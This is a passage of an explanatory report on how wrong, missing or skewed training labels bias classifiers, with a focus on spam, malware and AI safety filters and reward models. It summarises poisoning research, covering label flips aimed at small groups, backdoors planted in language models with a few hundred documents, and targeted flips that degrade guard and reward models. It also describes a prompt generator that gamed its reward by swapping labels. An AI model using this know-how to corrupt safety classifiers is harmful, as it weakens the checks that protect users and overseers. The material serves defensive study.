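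One flip moves the boundary as far as two omissions only when the threshold is one half. At a threshold of t, one flip has the effect of 1/(1 − t) omissions. That is 1.25 omissions for a cautious filter that flags at 0.2 and ten for a lenient one that flags at 0.9. Flips affect the lenient filter so much because they cap the probability of a "harmful" label at 1 − ρ, even for obviously harmful examples, while omissions impose no cap.

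All of this assumes an algorithm flexible enough to find the best rule. With a more limited one, omitting an example can move the boundary in the opposite direction. In the earlier six-example set (harmful at 1, 2 and 3, harmless at −1, −2 and −3), flipping the label at x = 3 moved the least-squares boundary from 0 to 1.56. Deleting that example instead moves the boundary to −0.19, so the classifier flags more. The fitted line was above the example's label of +1 at that point, so the example had been holding the line down. Deleting the example at x = 1 moves the boundary to 0.30, in the expected direction.

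### Gaps and clusters within a class

Elkan warns that deleting examples by a fixed rule can introduce bias if the rule is correlated with some property of the examples. The remaining examples may then be unrepresentative of their class, even if the proportions between classes are correct.

Suppose the developer of the running example discards every doubtful input, meaning those between x = −1 and x = 1. This removes 48% of each class and leaves the proportions unchanged. Every boundary between −1 and 1 now makes the same number of errors on the training set, so an algorithm that only minimizes that number can't distinguish between them. On unfiltered inputs, however, a boundary at −1 has a miss rate of 2.3% and a false alarm rate of 50%, and a boundary at 1 has the reverse. Logistic regression would still put the boundary at 0, because it assumes a smooth, symmetrical curve, which is correct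 in this example. With a real classifier, nobody can check such an assumption without labelled examples from the gap.

Too many examples of one class in a region can also do damage. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2025) describes a region where inputs are equally likely to belong to either of two classes, but the training set contains many extra examples from one of them. Suppose the region holds 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, and someone adds 50 more harmless ones, with every message correctly labeled. The share of harmful labels falls from 50% to 40%, so a classifier that goes by the local majority passes every message in the region.

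This can happen without an attacker. To imitate careless data collection, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 5,000 texts, mostly book passages, of which at most 2% were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the maximum for political bias. These models generate text instead of classifying it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about classifiers, but it shows that a small share of one-sided examples may be enough to bias a large model.

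### Selection that depends on the input

In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) sorts samples by what determines whether an example gets into the training set. If selection is random, the sample is unbiased. If selection depends only on the label, the class proportions change and Elkan's correction applies. If it depends only on the input x, the sample over-represents some inputs, but the probability of harm at each x stays the same. This is called covariate shift. If selection depends on both, the labels can misrepresent the probability of harm even at a single x.

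Covariate shift affects only some algorithms. Zadrozny calls a learner "local" if, with enough data, its output depends only on the probability of each class at each x, and "global" if it also depends on how common each x is. Logistic regression is local in this analysis, and naive Bayes (which treats features as independent within a class) is global. A support vector machine is affected only if it cannot separate the classes perfectly.

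In an experiment on the Adult census dataset, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set, then tested the classifiers on the full population. As the training set grew, logistic regression became as accurate as a version trained on unbiased data. Naive Bayes made more errors as biased data was added, and the gap between the support vector machine and its unbiased version did not shrink. Decision trees did surprisingly well, given that the analysis had classed them as global.

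Logistic regression is local only if the true probabilities follow the curve it fits. Suppose messages come in two dialects, and x is one unit higher in dialect B for both harmful and harmless messages. The right boundary is x = 0 for dialect A and x = 1 for dialect B, but the algorithm can set only one cut-off for both. If the dialects are equally common in training, the best cut-off is 0.5, and the filter flags 30.9% of harmless messages in dialect B. If 90% of the messages are in dialect A, the best cut-off is 0.08, and that share rises to 46.9%. With dialect B's own cut-off, it would be 15.9%. With enough data, an algorithm that could set a separate cut-off for each dialect would find both right boundaries, even from the skewed sample.

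The standard remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to examples that the sample under-represents. Zadrozny proved that if selection depends only on x, weighting each example by

P(selected) / P(selected | x)

makes the expected training error equal to the error in the full population. Estimating these probabilities takes only unlabelled inputs from the population. The proof requires every kind of input to have some chance of selection, since no weight can bring back a malware family with no examples at all.

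Even where the theory applies, the weights can be hard to estimate. Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024), in *DCAST*, tested biased sampling on 11 datasets, one of them for spam. For each class, they used clustering to find a group of similar examples, then drew 27 of the 30 training examples from that group and three from the rest. The classes stayed balanced, so checking class proportions would not have revealed the bias. On every dataset except one of handwritten digits, this method lowered accuracy on the original test data more than any other sampling method they tried, including random samples with the same target size.

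Importance weighting often lowered accuracy compared with leaving the bias uncorrected. One method, kernel mean matching, significantly lowered the accuracy of neural networks on eight of the 11 datasets, and another lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on ten. Tepeli and Gonçalves did better with self-training, in which the classifier labels new examples and learns from them. Their version picks varied examples separately for each class. It improved neural networks on all 11 datasets at a moderate diversity setting, but made little difference to most of the logistic regression and random forest models. Ordinary self-training, which picks the examples the classifier is most sure about, harmed neural networks on ten datasets. These experiments used only 30 labelled examples per class, and weights may be easier to estimate from more data.

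### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

Some systems affect which labels they will later learn from. If a spam filter blocks a message, the recipient never sees it, so they cannot report it or mark it as safe. This is called the selective labels problem, where outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Zadrozny gives a medical example, in which researchers can observe a treatment's side effects only in patients whom doctors chose to treat.

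If the earlier decision used only information that the new classifier also has, the result is a gap like the one above. The old filter blocked everything beyond its boundary, so the new classifier has no recent labels there and has to extrapolate.

The problem is worse when only messages that a human moderator let through receive labels, and the moderator used information the classifier doesn't have. Suppose 100 messages look the same to the classifier, and half are harmful. The moderator, who also sees each sender's history, blocks 40 of the harmful messages and 10 of the harmless ones. Of the 50 messages that get through and are labeled, 10 are harmful, so the classifier learns that such messages are harmful 20% of the time. If it then replaces the moderator, it will pass all 100. Weighting examples by x, the features the classifier sees, cannot fix this because all these messages have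 the same x and would get the same weight.

Zadrozny's remedy is to give the classifier every variable that influenced which messages were selected, which here means including the sender's history. If those records no longer exist, the developer needs labels for some of the blocked messages, preferably a random sample.

### Weighting in deep networks

Example weights affect the decision boundary when a classifier has to accept some errors to avoid others. A straight line fitted to a curved pattern will misclassify some examples, and the weights influence which ones. A large neural network that fits every training example has no training errors for the weights to trade off.

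Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 images of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared. It also faded when they flipped 5% of the labels in each class, because the network could still fit all the labels. Removing images from one class had a lasting effect, and giving the remaining images more weight did not offset it.

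The loss function explains why. For an example that a network already classifies correctly with a high score z, the logistic penalty is close to e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by ln 256, or about 5.5. Once the network has separated the classes, further training can keep reducing the penalty by scaling up all the scores, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. For linear classifiers, the boundary then provably approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that weights change how fast this happens but not where the boundary ends up. They also found that the weights do permanently shift the boundary when a linear classifier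 cannot separate the data.

In the six-example set, the widest-margin boundary is at 0, halfway between −1 and 1. It stays there if the example at x = 1 gets a weight of 100 or appears 100 times. Deleting that example moves the boundary to 0.5. Duplicating or down-weighting examples thus has no lasting effect on such a classifier, but omitting them can have one.

Most developers stop training long before the effect of the weights disappears. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights probably influence a guard model fine-tuned for a few epochs, by an amount that depends on when training stops.

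Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without re-weighting, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace and did well on both groups by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the final classifier is the same with or without re-weighting.

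In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2022), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues argue that large networks are insensitive to weights because of the exponential tail of the usual loss functions, not inherently. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, as 1/z^α for high scores z. A weight of w then acts like dividing the score by w^(1/α), and this effect does not fade as scores grow. In one theoretical setting, they prove that the widest-margin classifier gets at least one in eight examples wrong on a balanced test set, while their method's error approaches zero with enough data. Their result requires weights equal to the cube of the class imbalance, or about 1,000 for a ratio of ten to one. In tests on image data, their loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over the usual loss with weights.

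Developers could also limit how large the scores get. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting examples, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With L2 regularisation, the effect of an example's weight depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to set the two together.

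In a partial replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) again found that the effect of weights on cat and dog images faded, this time after about 230 epochs, and that L2 regularisation restored some of it when the classes were balanced. When one class had up to 16 times as many images as the other, weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without regularisation. This result is more important because correcting imbalance is the main reason to use class weights, but it rests on three runs per setting and training sets of different sizes. Vo also tried to test weights under covariate shift, but every network scored about 50% on a two-class task, so the test gives no evidence about the effect of weights.

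Other evidence also favours removing examples over reweighting them for large networks, though not uniformly. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that removing some majority-group examples can give low error on the minority group, whereas giving the minority more weight fails to do so. It also cites later work in which both methods were competitive on common benchmarks.

### Pruning and rare groups

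Developers increasingly train on a selected part of their data to save computing time. Even a random selection can leave out small groups. Many malware families in EMBER2024 are tiny, and a random 10% sample of the dataset would contain no files from a given five-file family 59% of the time.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured how training on a subset of the data affects groups that are rare within their class. In one dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. As the random training samples got smaller, average accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, fell substantially.

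Many selection methods score each example by how hard it is to learn. In one comparison on five datasets, two such scores, based on a trained model's errors and its uncertainty, were better than chance on every dataset at identifying examples that broke the usual pattern. One of the datasets was CivilComments, a set of online comments used to train toxicity classifiers. A developer who keeps only the examples these scores rate as easy risks discarding the ones that break the pattern. Scores based on an example's position among similar ones carried less of this risk on realistic data. Keeping the hard examples sometimes gave a more balanced training set, but Dharmasiri and colleagues found that this did not reliably protect the group on which the model performed worst.

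Some newer methods change which examples they select as training proceeds. According to *RCAP* (2026), the leading ones don't account for worst-group accuracy and can neglect harder classes even when all classes are the same size. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) examined a simpler approach, the common practice of removing inactive users from recommendation-system data, and found that the strictest rule kept only 0.12% of the users in a Yelp dataset.

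Developers can correct an imbalance by selecting equal numbers of examples from each group, as *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) demonstrates on coloured digits where one group makes up 99% of the data. But they must first identify the groups and have a group label for every example. Dharmasiri and colleagues point out that such labels are often unavailable, ambiguous or expensive.

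## How many wrong labels does it take?

The share of wrong labels it takes to harm a classifier depends on who picks which labels to flip, how the classifier learns and which errors the researchers count. When researchers flip 5% of the labels in an image dataset at random, some classifiers lose five percentage points of accuracy and others lose less than one. If all the wrong labels fall on one small group, mislabeling half a percent of the dataset can make a classifier wrong about most of that group while barely changing its overall accuracy.

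### Random flips

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) flipped labels in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), two standard collections of small greyscale images with ten classes each. From each collection they took 8,000 images for training and 2,000 with clean labels for testing. They picked training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. The table shows the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

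| Data and classifier | Clean accuracy | Loss at 5% flipped | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

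Flips like these are uniform noise, which does little lasting harm to logistic regression when there is enough data. There probably wasn't enough here, because with 784 pixels per image and ten classes, logistic regression fits 7,850 parameters to 8,000 images and has few labels to average over. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample, so when a wrong label causes errors in some trees, the others can outvote them.

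The choice of classifier mattered more than the noise. With a fifth of its training labels wrong, the random forest still beat both linear classifiers trained on clean labels. Small differences in the table mean little, though, because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed. At 5% noise, the random forest misclassified only 11 more MNIST test images than it did with clean labels. On Fashion-MNIST, it misclassified 14 more at 5% noise but only four more at 20%, which is hard to explain except by chance.

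Even random flips can do far more damage if a later training step concentrates them. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, flipped 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then trained on a quarter of the data. Accuracy was 81.8% when they chose that quarter at random, but 27.5% when they used the examples that a common pruning score rated hardest.

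The score favours examples that a briefly trained model gets badly wrong, and these often include mislabelled ones. If the selected quarter includes every mislabelled example, 40% of its labels are wrong instead of 10%. Losing easy examples probably causes some of the damage too. The same score also failed on CIFAR-10 labels with real human mistakes. On Food-101, a set of food photographs whose labels are more often ambiguous than wrong, selecting hard examples did 4.9 to 8.4 points worse than random selection.

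### Why overall accuracy falls slowly

In the running example, accuracy did not reflect most of the damage from one-sided flips. The correct boundary is at the bottom of the error curve, where the curve is nearly flat, so the first few flips hardly change the total number of errors.

| Harmful labels flipped | Rise in miss rate (points) | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 0.03 |
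| 10% | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 0.78 |

Doubling the share of flipped labels from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the rise in the miss rate but more than quadruples the drop in accuracy. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, replacing a small share ε of the data with bad data moves the fitted parameters in proportion to ε. The loss on clean data then usually rises in proportion to ε².

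Real damage often follows a different curve. When Halder and colleagues corrupted random parts of the text used to train language models, the harm grew as a non-integer power of ε, and larger models were more sensitive. For logistic regression on MNIST, flipping the first 5% of labels did 2.4 points of damage, and flipping another 15% added only 4.7. Random flips do not shift the boundary steadily in one direction, so most of that damage probably came from fitting individual wrong labels. The damage at one flip rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage at another.

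### Flips chosen to lower accuracy

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do much more damage with the same number of flips. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), flipping a chosen 10% of labels raised the error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 2.5% to 21.75% on one artificial dataset. That is nearly two extra errors per flip, which is close to the limit for algorithms that minimize disagreements with the training labels, though that limit does not cover SVMs.

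The number also depends on the attacker's aim. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, found that attacks designed to lower accuracy were not well suited to making a classifier treat men and women differently. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), an attacker planting a backdoor through labels alone can flip 1,500 of 50,000 labels (3%), knows the trigger, and can train models on the same images.

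### Wrong labels in one group

An attacker who only wants to damage one subpopulation can need far fewer wrong labels. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues trained a large image network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and divided the data into 100 clusters of similar images. They added mislabeled images without changing the existing labels. In the worst case, 126 added images, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error on one cluster by 74 percentage points. Across the five worst-hit clusters, accuracy on all other images fell by an average of only 1.3 points.

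The 74-point figure is the increase in error for the most vulnerable of the 100 clusters, compared with a clean network that was 86.3% accurate overall. When the attacker added as many wrong labels as each cluster had correct ones, error rose by an average of 62 points in the five worst-hit clusters and 52 points in the ten worst-hit. The test set has about 100 images per cluster, so choosing the worst result after testing favours clusters where chance increased the measured error.

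The attacker in this experiment did not have the training data but knew the network's design and had a similar set of images. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the clusters with a different network, even the worst-hit cluster's error rose by only about 16 points. Much of the damage therefore depended on finding groups of images that the target network itself treats as similar.

They found large effects on other data too. In a test of gender classification from face photographs, adding 29 images raised the error on one group by 50 points. With film reviews, the same ratio of one wrong label to each correct one raised the error on the worst-hit group by 20 points, and a ratio of two to one raised it by 51.

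### Majority vote within a group

A theorem by Jagielski and colleagues explains why small groups can be vulnerable. It assumes that the data consist of separate groups and that the learning algorithm gives every example in a group the same answer, using only that group's labels. If the algorithm minimises errors, it picks the majority label. Adding a wrongly labelled copy of every example in a group then produces a tie, and the algorithm cannot tell which half is correct.

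The smallest of k groups contains at most n/k of the n training examples, so that many additions are always enough to produce a tie somewhere. A tighter limit is possible if the smallest group's share of the population, γ, is known. Fewer than 2γn additions are then enough with probability at least

1 − e^(−γn/2)

With 1,000 examples in five groups, the first limit is 200 additions. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, the second limit is 20 additions, and it holds with a probability of 99.3%.

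Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, extended the theorem to attackers who flip existing labels, where the attacker needs just over half of the group. Within a group, one flip does the work of two additions. If the group has m examples and careless labelling has already corrupted a share q of them, the attacker needs slightly more than

m(1/2 − q) flips or m(1 − 2q) additions

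Ordinary labelling errors reduce the number of labels an attacker has to flip or add. If 10 labels in a group of 100 messages are already wrong, the attacker can make wrong labels the majority by flipping 41 correct labels or adding 81 mislabelled messages. If all the labels were correct, it would take 51 flips or 101 additions.

The theorem applies only to algorithms that decide group by group. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that nearest-neighbour classifiers and some very flexible linear models behave this way, and suggesting that neural networks do too. In their own experiments, neural networks did so only partly. Even when a group had twice as many wrong labels as correct ones, its accuracy never fell to zero, whereas a strict majority vote would have got every example wrong.

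### Why some groups are easier to damage

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied linear SVMs, which can't treat each group separately. They generated 1,430 artificial datasets, with ten random versions of each setting, and attacked 12,317 groups in them. For each group, they recorded how many examples a strong attacker, who could choose both the inputs and their labels, had to add before the SVM misclassified half the group.

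In one dataset with well-separated classes, the attacker had to add examples equal to between 5% and 36% of the training set, depending on the group. In a dataset with heavily overlapping classes, where many examples are already close to the boundary, even the hardest group required adding only 3.5%.

The best predictor of how hard a group was to attack was how much worse a classifier would have to do on the clean data as a whole to get that group wrong. If a straight boundary can cut off the group without misclassifying its neighbours, the classifier does only slightly worse overall and the attack needs few examples. Rose and colleagues found the same pattern in 2,736 attacks on groups in the Adult census dataset. Neither a group's size nor the clean classifier's accuracy on it predicted the difficulty. One group was twice as hard to attack as another of similar size and distance from the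 boundary, although the clean classifier classified both perfectly.

This also explains why group size matters in the theorem but not in these experiments. An algorithm that decides group by group can get one group wrong without affecting the rest, so the number of wrong labels needed depends only on the labels inside that group. A linear classifier usually has to get some of the group's neighbours wrong as well, and their correct labels make the attack harder, so a group's position can matter more than its size.

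### Larger models

If flexibility makes it easier to treat groups separately, larger models should be more vulnerable. Gupta and colleagues tested this in 1,626 experiments on three datasets: Adult, CivilComments (online comments) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). They defined groups by attributes such as education, hair colour or the religion a comment mentions, and flipped either half or two-thirds of the labels in one group at a time. The table shows how much greater the average damage (the group's loss of accuracy) was for the largest model than for the smallest.

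| Dataset | Half of the group flipped | Two-thirds flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82% more damage | 89% more |
| CivilComments | 27% more | 45% more |
| CelebA | no difference | 22% more |

Group size had a strong effect that the averages don't show. For large groups, all the models did about equally badly, differing by only one or two points when two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels did little damage in any model for the smallest groups.

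Model size mattered most in intermediate cases. One group consisted of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhism among 269,037 training comments. After the researchers flipped two-thirds of the group's labels, accuracy on such comments fell by 2 points for BERT Tiny, the smallest language model, and by 82 points for BERT Medium. A toxicity filter with this error would flag harmless comments because they mention Buddhism. The larger model had learned to treat these comments as a separate group, which ordinarily helps accuracy but here let the wrong labels determine its predictions for the whole group.

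The trend does not always hold. With two-thirds of the labels flipped, the largest language model was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of 32 comment groups and at least as accurate on the other 11. Gupta and colleagues do not report repeating each experiment with different random seeds, and their models are much smaller than many current guard models. Other work supports the trend, however. Jagielski and colleagues' attacks generally did more damage to larger models, and Bowen and colleagues found that larger language models were more vulnerable to backdoors, except in the Gemma 2 family.

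The resistance of small groups also limits what we can conclude from the majority theorem. The theorem implies that very few flipped labels are enough to change a model's answers on a tiny group, but a real model may have too few examples to learn the group as a separate category. Its answers then depend on similar examples in other groups, which still have correct labels.

### A share of what?

Reporting flipped labels as a percentage of the whole dataset can understate an attack on one group. If the group makes up a share γ of the data and an attacker flips a share f of the group's labels, the share of all labels flipped is γf. In the Buddhism example, the 209 flipped labels were 0.08% of all labels but 67% of the group's.

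In the preprint *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which was 0.5% of all labels but 26% of the trucks in the training set. A sound classifier trained on these labels classified 96% of test trucks as cars. Dahme tested only one small network, and the preprint reports flipping 192 truck labels in its 2% setting, although the training set holds only about 182 trucks.

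The absolute number can be more informative than either percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The majority theorem gives a similar reason to distrust percentages of the whole dataset when the wrong labels are in one group. If a developer makes a malware dataset ten times larger without adding files from a particular family, the number of wrong labels needed to corrupt that family stays the same, but the percentage falls by a factor of ten. The attack becomes harder only if the developer adds correctly labelled files from that family or from families the detector treats as similar.

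### When a study reports that x% is enough

The table compares the conditions behind these results. An attack is stronger when the attacker knows the training data or the model, and a weak baseline makes it harder to tell how much of a classifier's error the attack caused.

| Study | What the attacker knew | Group attacked | Repeats | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | nothing (random flips) | all classes, 8,000 images | one seed | 77% to 95% accuracy |
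| Jagielski and colleagues | network design, similar images | worst of 100 clusters | not stated | 86.3% accuracy |
| Rose and colleagues | training data and type of classifier | thousands of groups of varying size | ten datasets per artificial setting | varied on purpose |
| Gupta and colleagues | which examples belong to the group | 29 to 60,026 examples | not stated | a clean model of each size |
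| Dahme | the labels, with access to change them | about 182 trucks | three seeds | 87.6% accuracy |

The truck result looks weaker because cars make up about 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answers "car" would be nearly as accurate as the clean network. The majority theorem would require more than 91 flips, yet 48 were enough. With so few trucks among thousands of cars, the network may not have learned to recognise trucks reliably even from clean labels. Flipping the same 0.5% could have much less effect on a classifier trained on thousands of trucks.

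A successful attack also gives only an upper limit on the number of wrong labels needed, since a better attack might use far fewer. In Rose and colleagues' experiments, one version of their attack needed 647 added examples and another needed 87 for the same group in the same dataset. For the same reason, a failed attack with 87 examples would have been poor evidence that the group was safe.

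## What has been found in safety classifiers themselves?

In experiments, guard models and reward models lose little accuracy when labels are wrong at random, but much more when someone chooses which examples to corrupt. Observations from deployed systems are scarcer, and the best-documented ones concern spam. Email providers have seen large campaigns to get spam labelled as legitimate, but the published accounts don't measure how much these campaigns changed the filters. Audits of public safety datasets have reported error rates from 2% to 44%, partly because the auditors defined errors differently.

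### Random noise in guard models

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two small guard models on 127,465 conversations after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. The labels recorded whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the chatbot had refused. Na measured F1 on public test sets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are truly harmful) and recall (the share of harmful inputs that the model flags). The table gives the average F1 over the three tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Na calls the larger model LeanGuard.

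| Guard model | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | Average loss per 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, 395 million parameters | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 | 0.81 |
| T5, 220 million parameters | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 | 1.55 |

With 10% of its training labels wrong, LeanGuard still matched GuardReasoner-1B, which scored 82.05 after training on clean labels. GuardReasoner-1B is about three times LeanGuard's size and writes out its reasoning before each verdict. T5 lost accuracy almost twice as fast as LeanGuard, but the two differ in size, design and pretraining, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

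LeanGuard's score falls about as much as the theory of uniform noise would suggest. In Angluin and Laird's bound, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate, so a dataset with 25% noise should be about as useful as a clean one a quarter of the size. Na also trained LeanGuard on a clean quarter of the data, and it scored 81.43. Interpolating between the results for 20% and 30% noise gives a similar score of about 81.05 at 25%. The comparison is rough, since the bound describes a different kind of algorithm and the noise results for LeanGuard come from a single random seed.

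Na trained for only one pass through the data, which probably helped. Neural networks tend to learn the common pattern before they fit individual wrong labels, so a short training run leaves less time to memorise them.

Average F1 can hide large differences between guard models, though. In a separate test with clean labels, Na set each model's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless inputs. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%, although their F1 scores were within a point of each other. Na did not repeat this test on models trained with noisy labels. Uniform noise moves the boundary most when the threshold is far from one half, so a guard model set to raise very few false alarms could lose more than the table shows. Na also argues that reasoning guards are no more robust than simple ones, but neither model in the noise experiment wrote out its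 reasoning.

Small, targeted corruption of training data is far more dangerous than random noise. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) corrupted 1% of a guard model's training data and made the model misclassify nearly all inputs of the kinds they targeted.

### Cleaning a guard model's training data

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether removing wrong labels improves a guard model with 300 million parameters. The researchers, at Apple, removed training examples that the model still got badly wrong after repeated training, then retrained it and compared the results on four datasets. They measured F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which covers all thresholds and depends only on how well the model ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones.

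| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| ToxicChat | 0.492 | 0.589 | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| HarmBench | 0.846 | 0.988 | 1 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.931 |

F1 rose on every dataset, but AUPR rose only on WildGuard. On ToxicChat, F1 improved by almost ten points while the ranking got slightly worse. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from a better-placed boundary, and the developers might have achieved much of it by changing the threshold on the original model.

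HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so precision and AUPR are always perfect there. The F1 scores correspond to a fall in the miss rate from 26.7% to 2.3%, but this gain doesn't measure false alarms, since a model that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 1. The cleaning also removed examples for being hard, whether or not their labels were wrong.

Ilin and colleagues also added synthetic prompts, half safe and half unsafe, which changed the kinds of examples the model learned from. F1 on WildGuard fell from 0.829 to 0.776 with 100,000 extra prompts, but rose to 0.855 with a million. On ToxicChat, a million synthetic prompts gave an F1 of about 0.55, while a smaller selection that resembled real ToxicChat prompts gave 0.77. AUPR also rose, from 0.56 to 0.79, so in this case the model did get better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. However, the selection used real examples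 from ToxicChat's validation data, so it may help less on traffic from elsewhere.

One of Ilin and colleagues' training methods produced wrong labels by accident. They trained a language model to write new safe and unsafe prompts, and rewarded it whenever the guard model misclassified one. A harmful prompt labelled "safe" earned a high reward because the guard model correctly flagged it, which counted as a misclassification. The generator soon began to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa, which the researchers discovered by reading its output. The guard model's F1 on ToxicChat fell from 0.566 after one round of this training to 0.470 after two, and its AUPR fell from 0.776 to 0.694.

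### Swapped preferences in reward models

A wrong label in a reward model's training data marks the worse of two answers as the better one. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers from two safety datasets. They flipped the preferences in some pairs, chosen either at random or for their relevance to safety. The table shows the models' scores on the safety and general chat parts of RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better answer.

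| Model and test | No flips | 0.5% random | 5% random | 0.5% targeted | 5% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, safety | 92.3 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 71.8 |
| 1 billion, chat | 89.4 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| 3 billion, safety | 94.9 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 75.1 |
| 3 billion, chat | 89.1 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

About 510 targeted flips lowered the safety score more than 5,100 random ones did. The targeted flips hardly changed the chat score, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the damage. Shi and colleagues describe the effect of random flips as minimal, which is true of safety, but randomly flipping 5% of the labels lowered both models' chat scores by about five points each.

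Shi and colleagues then left the labels unchanged and removed the pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety. Removing 4% of the pairs raised the safety score of the smaller model from 92.3 to 94.2 and that of the larger one from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing the same number at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Targeted removal scored higher than random removal for both models at all five rates from 2% to 10%, though removing more than 4% brought no further gain.

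These improvements are small compared with the damage from targeted flips, and not much larger than the variation between runs. Flipping 0.5% of the preferences at random raised the smaller model's safety score by almost a point, which can only be due to chance. A higher score also does not prove that the removed pairs had wrong labels, since some may have been uninformative.

A preference dataset can also have a skewed mix of topics. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the part about avoiding harm, and "American" and "young" more often in the part about being helpful. When they trained language models directly on these preferences, the models could become more overcautious with some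 demographic groups than with others. This training used no separate reward model, so the result doesn't show what one would have learned.

### Experiments on a spam filter

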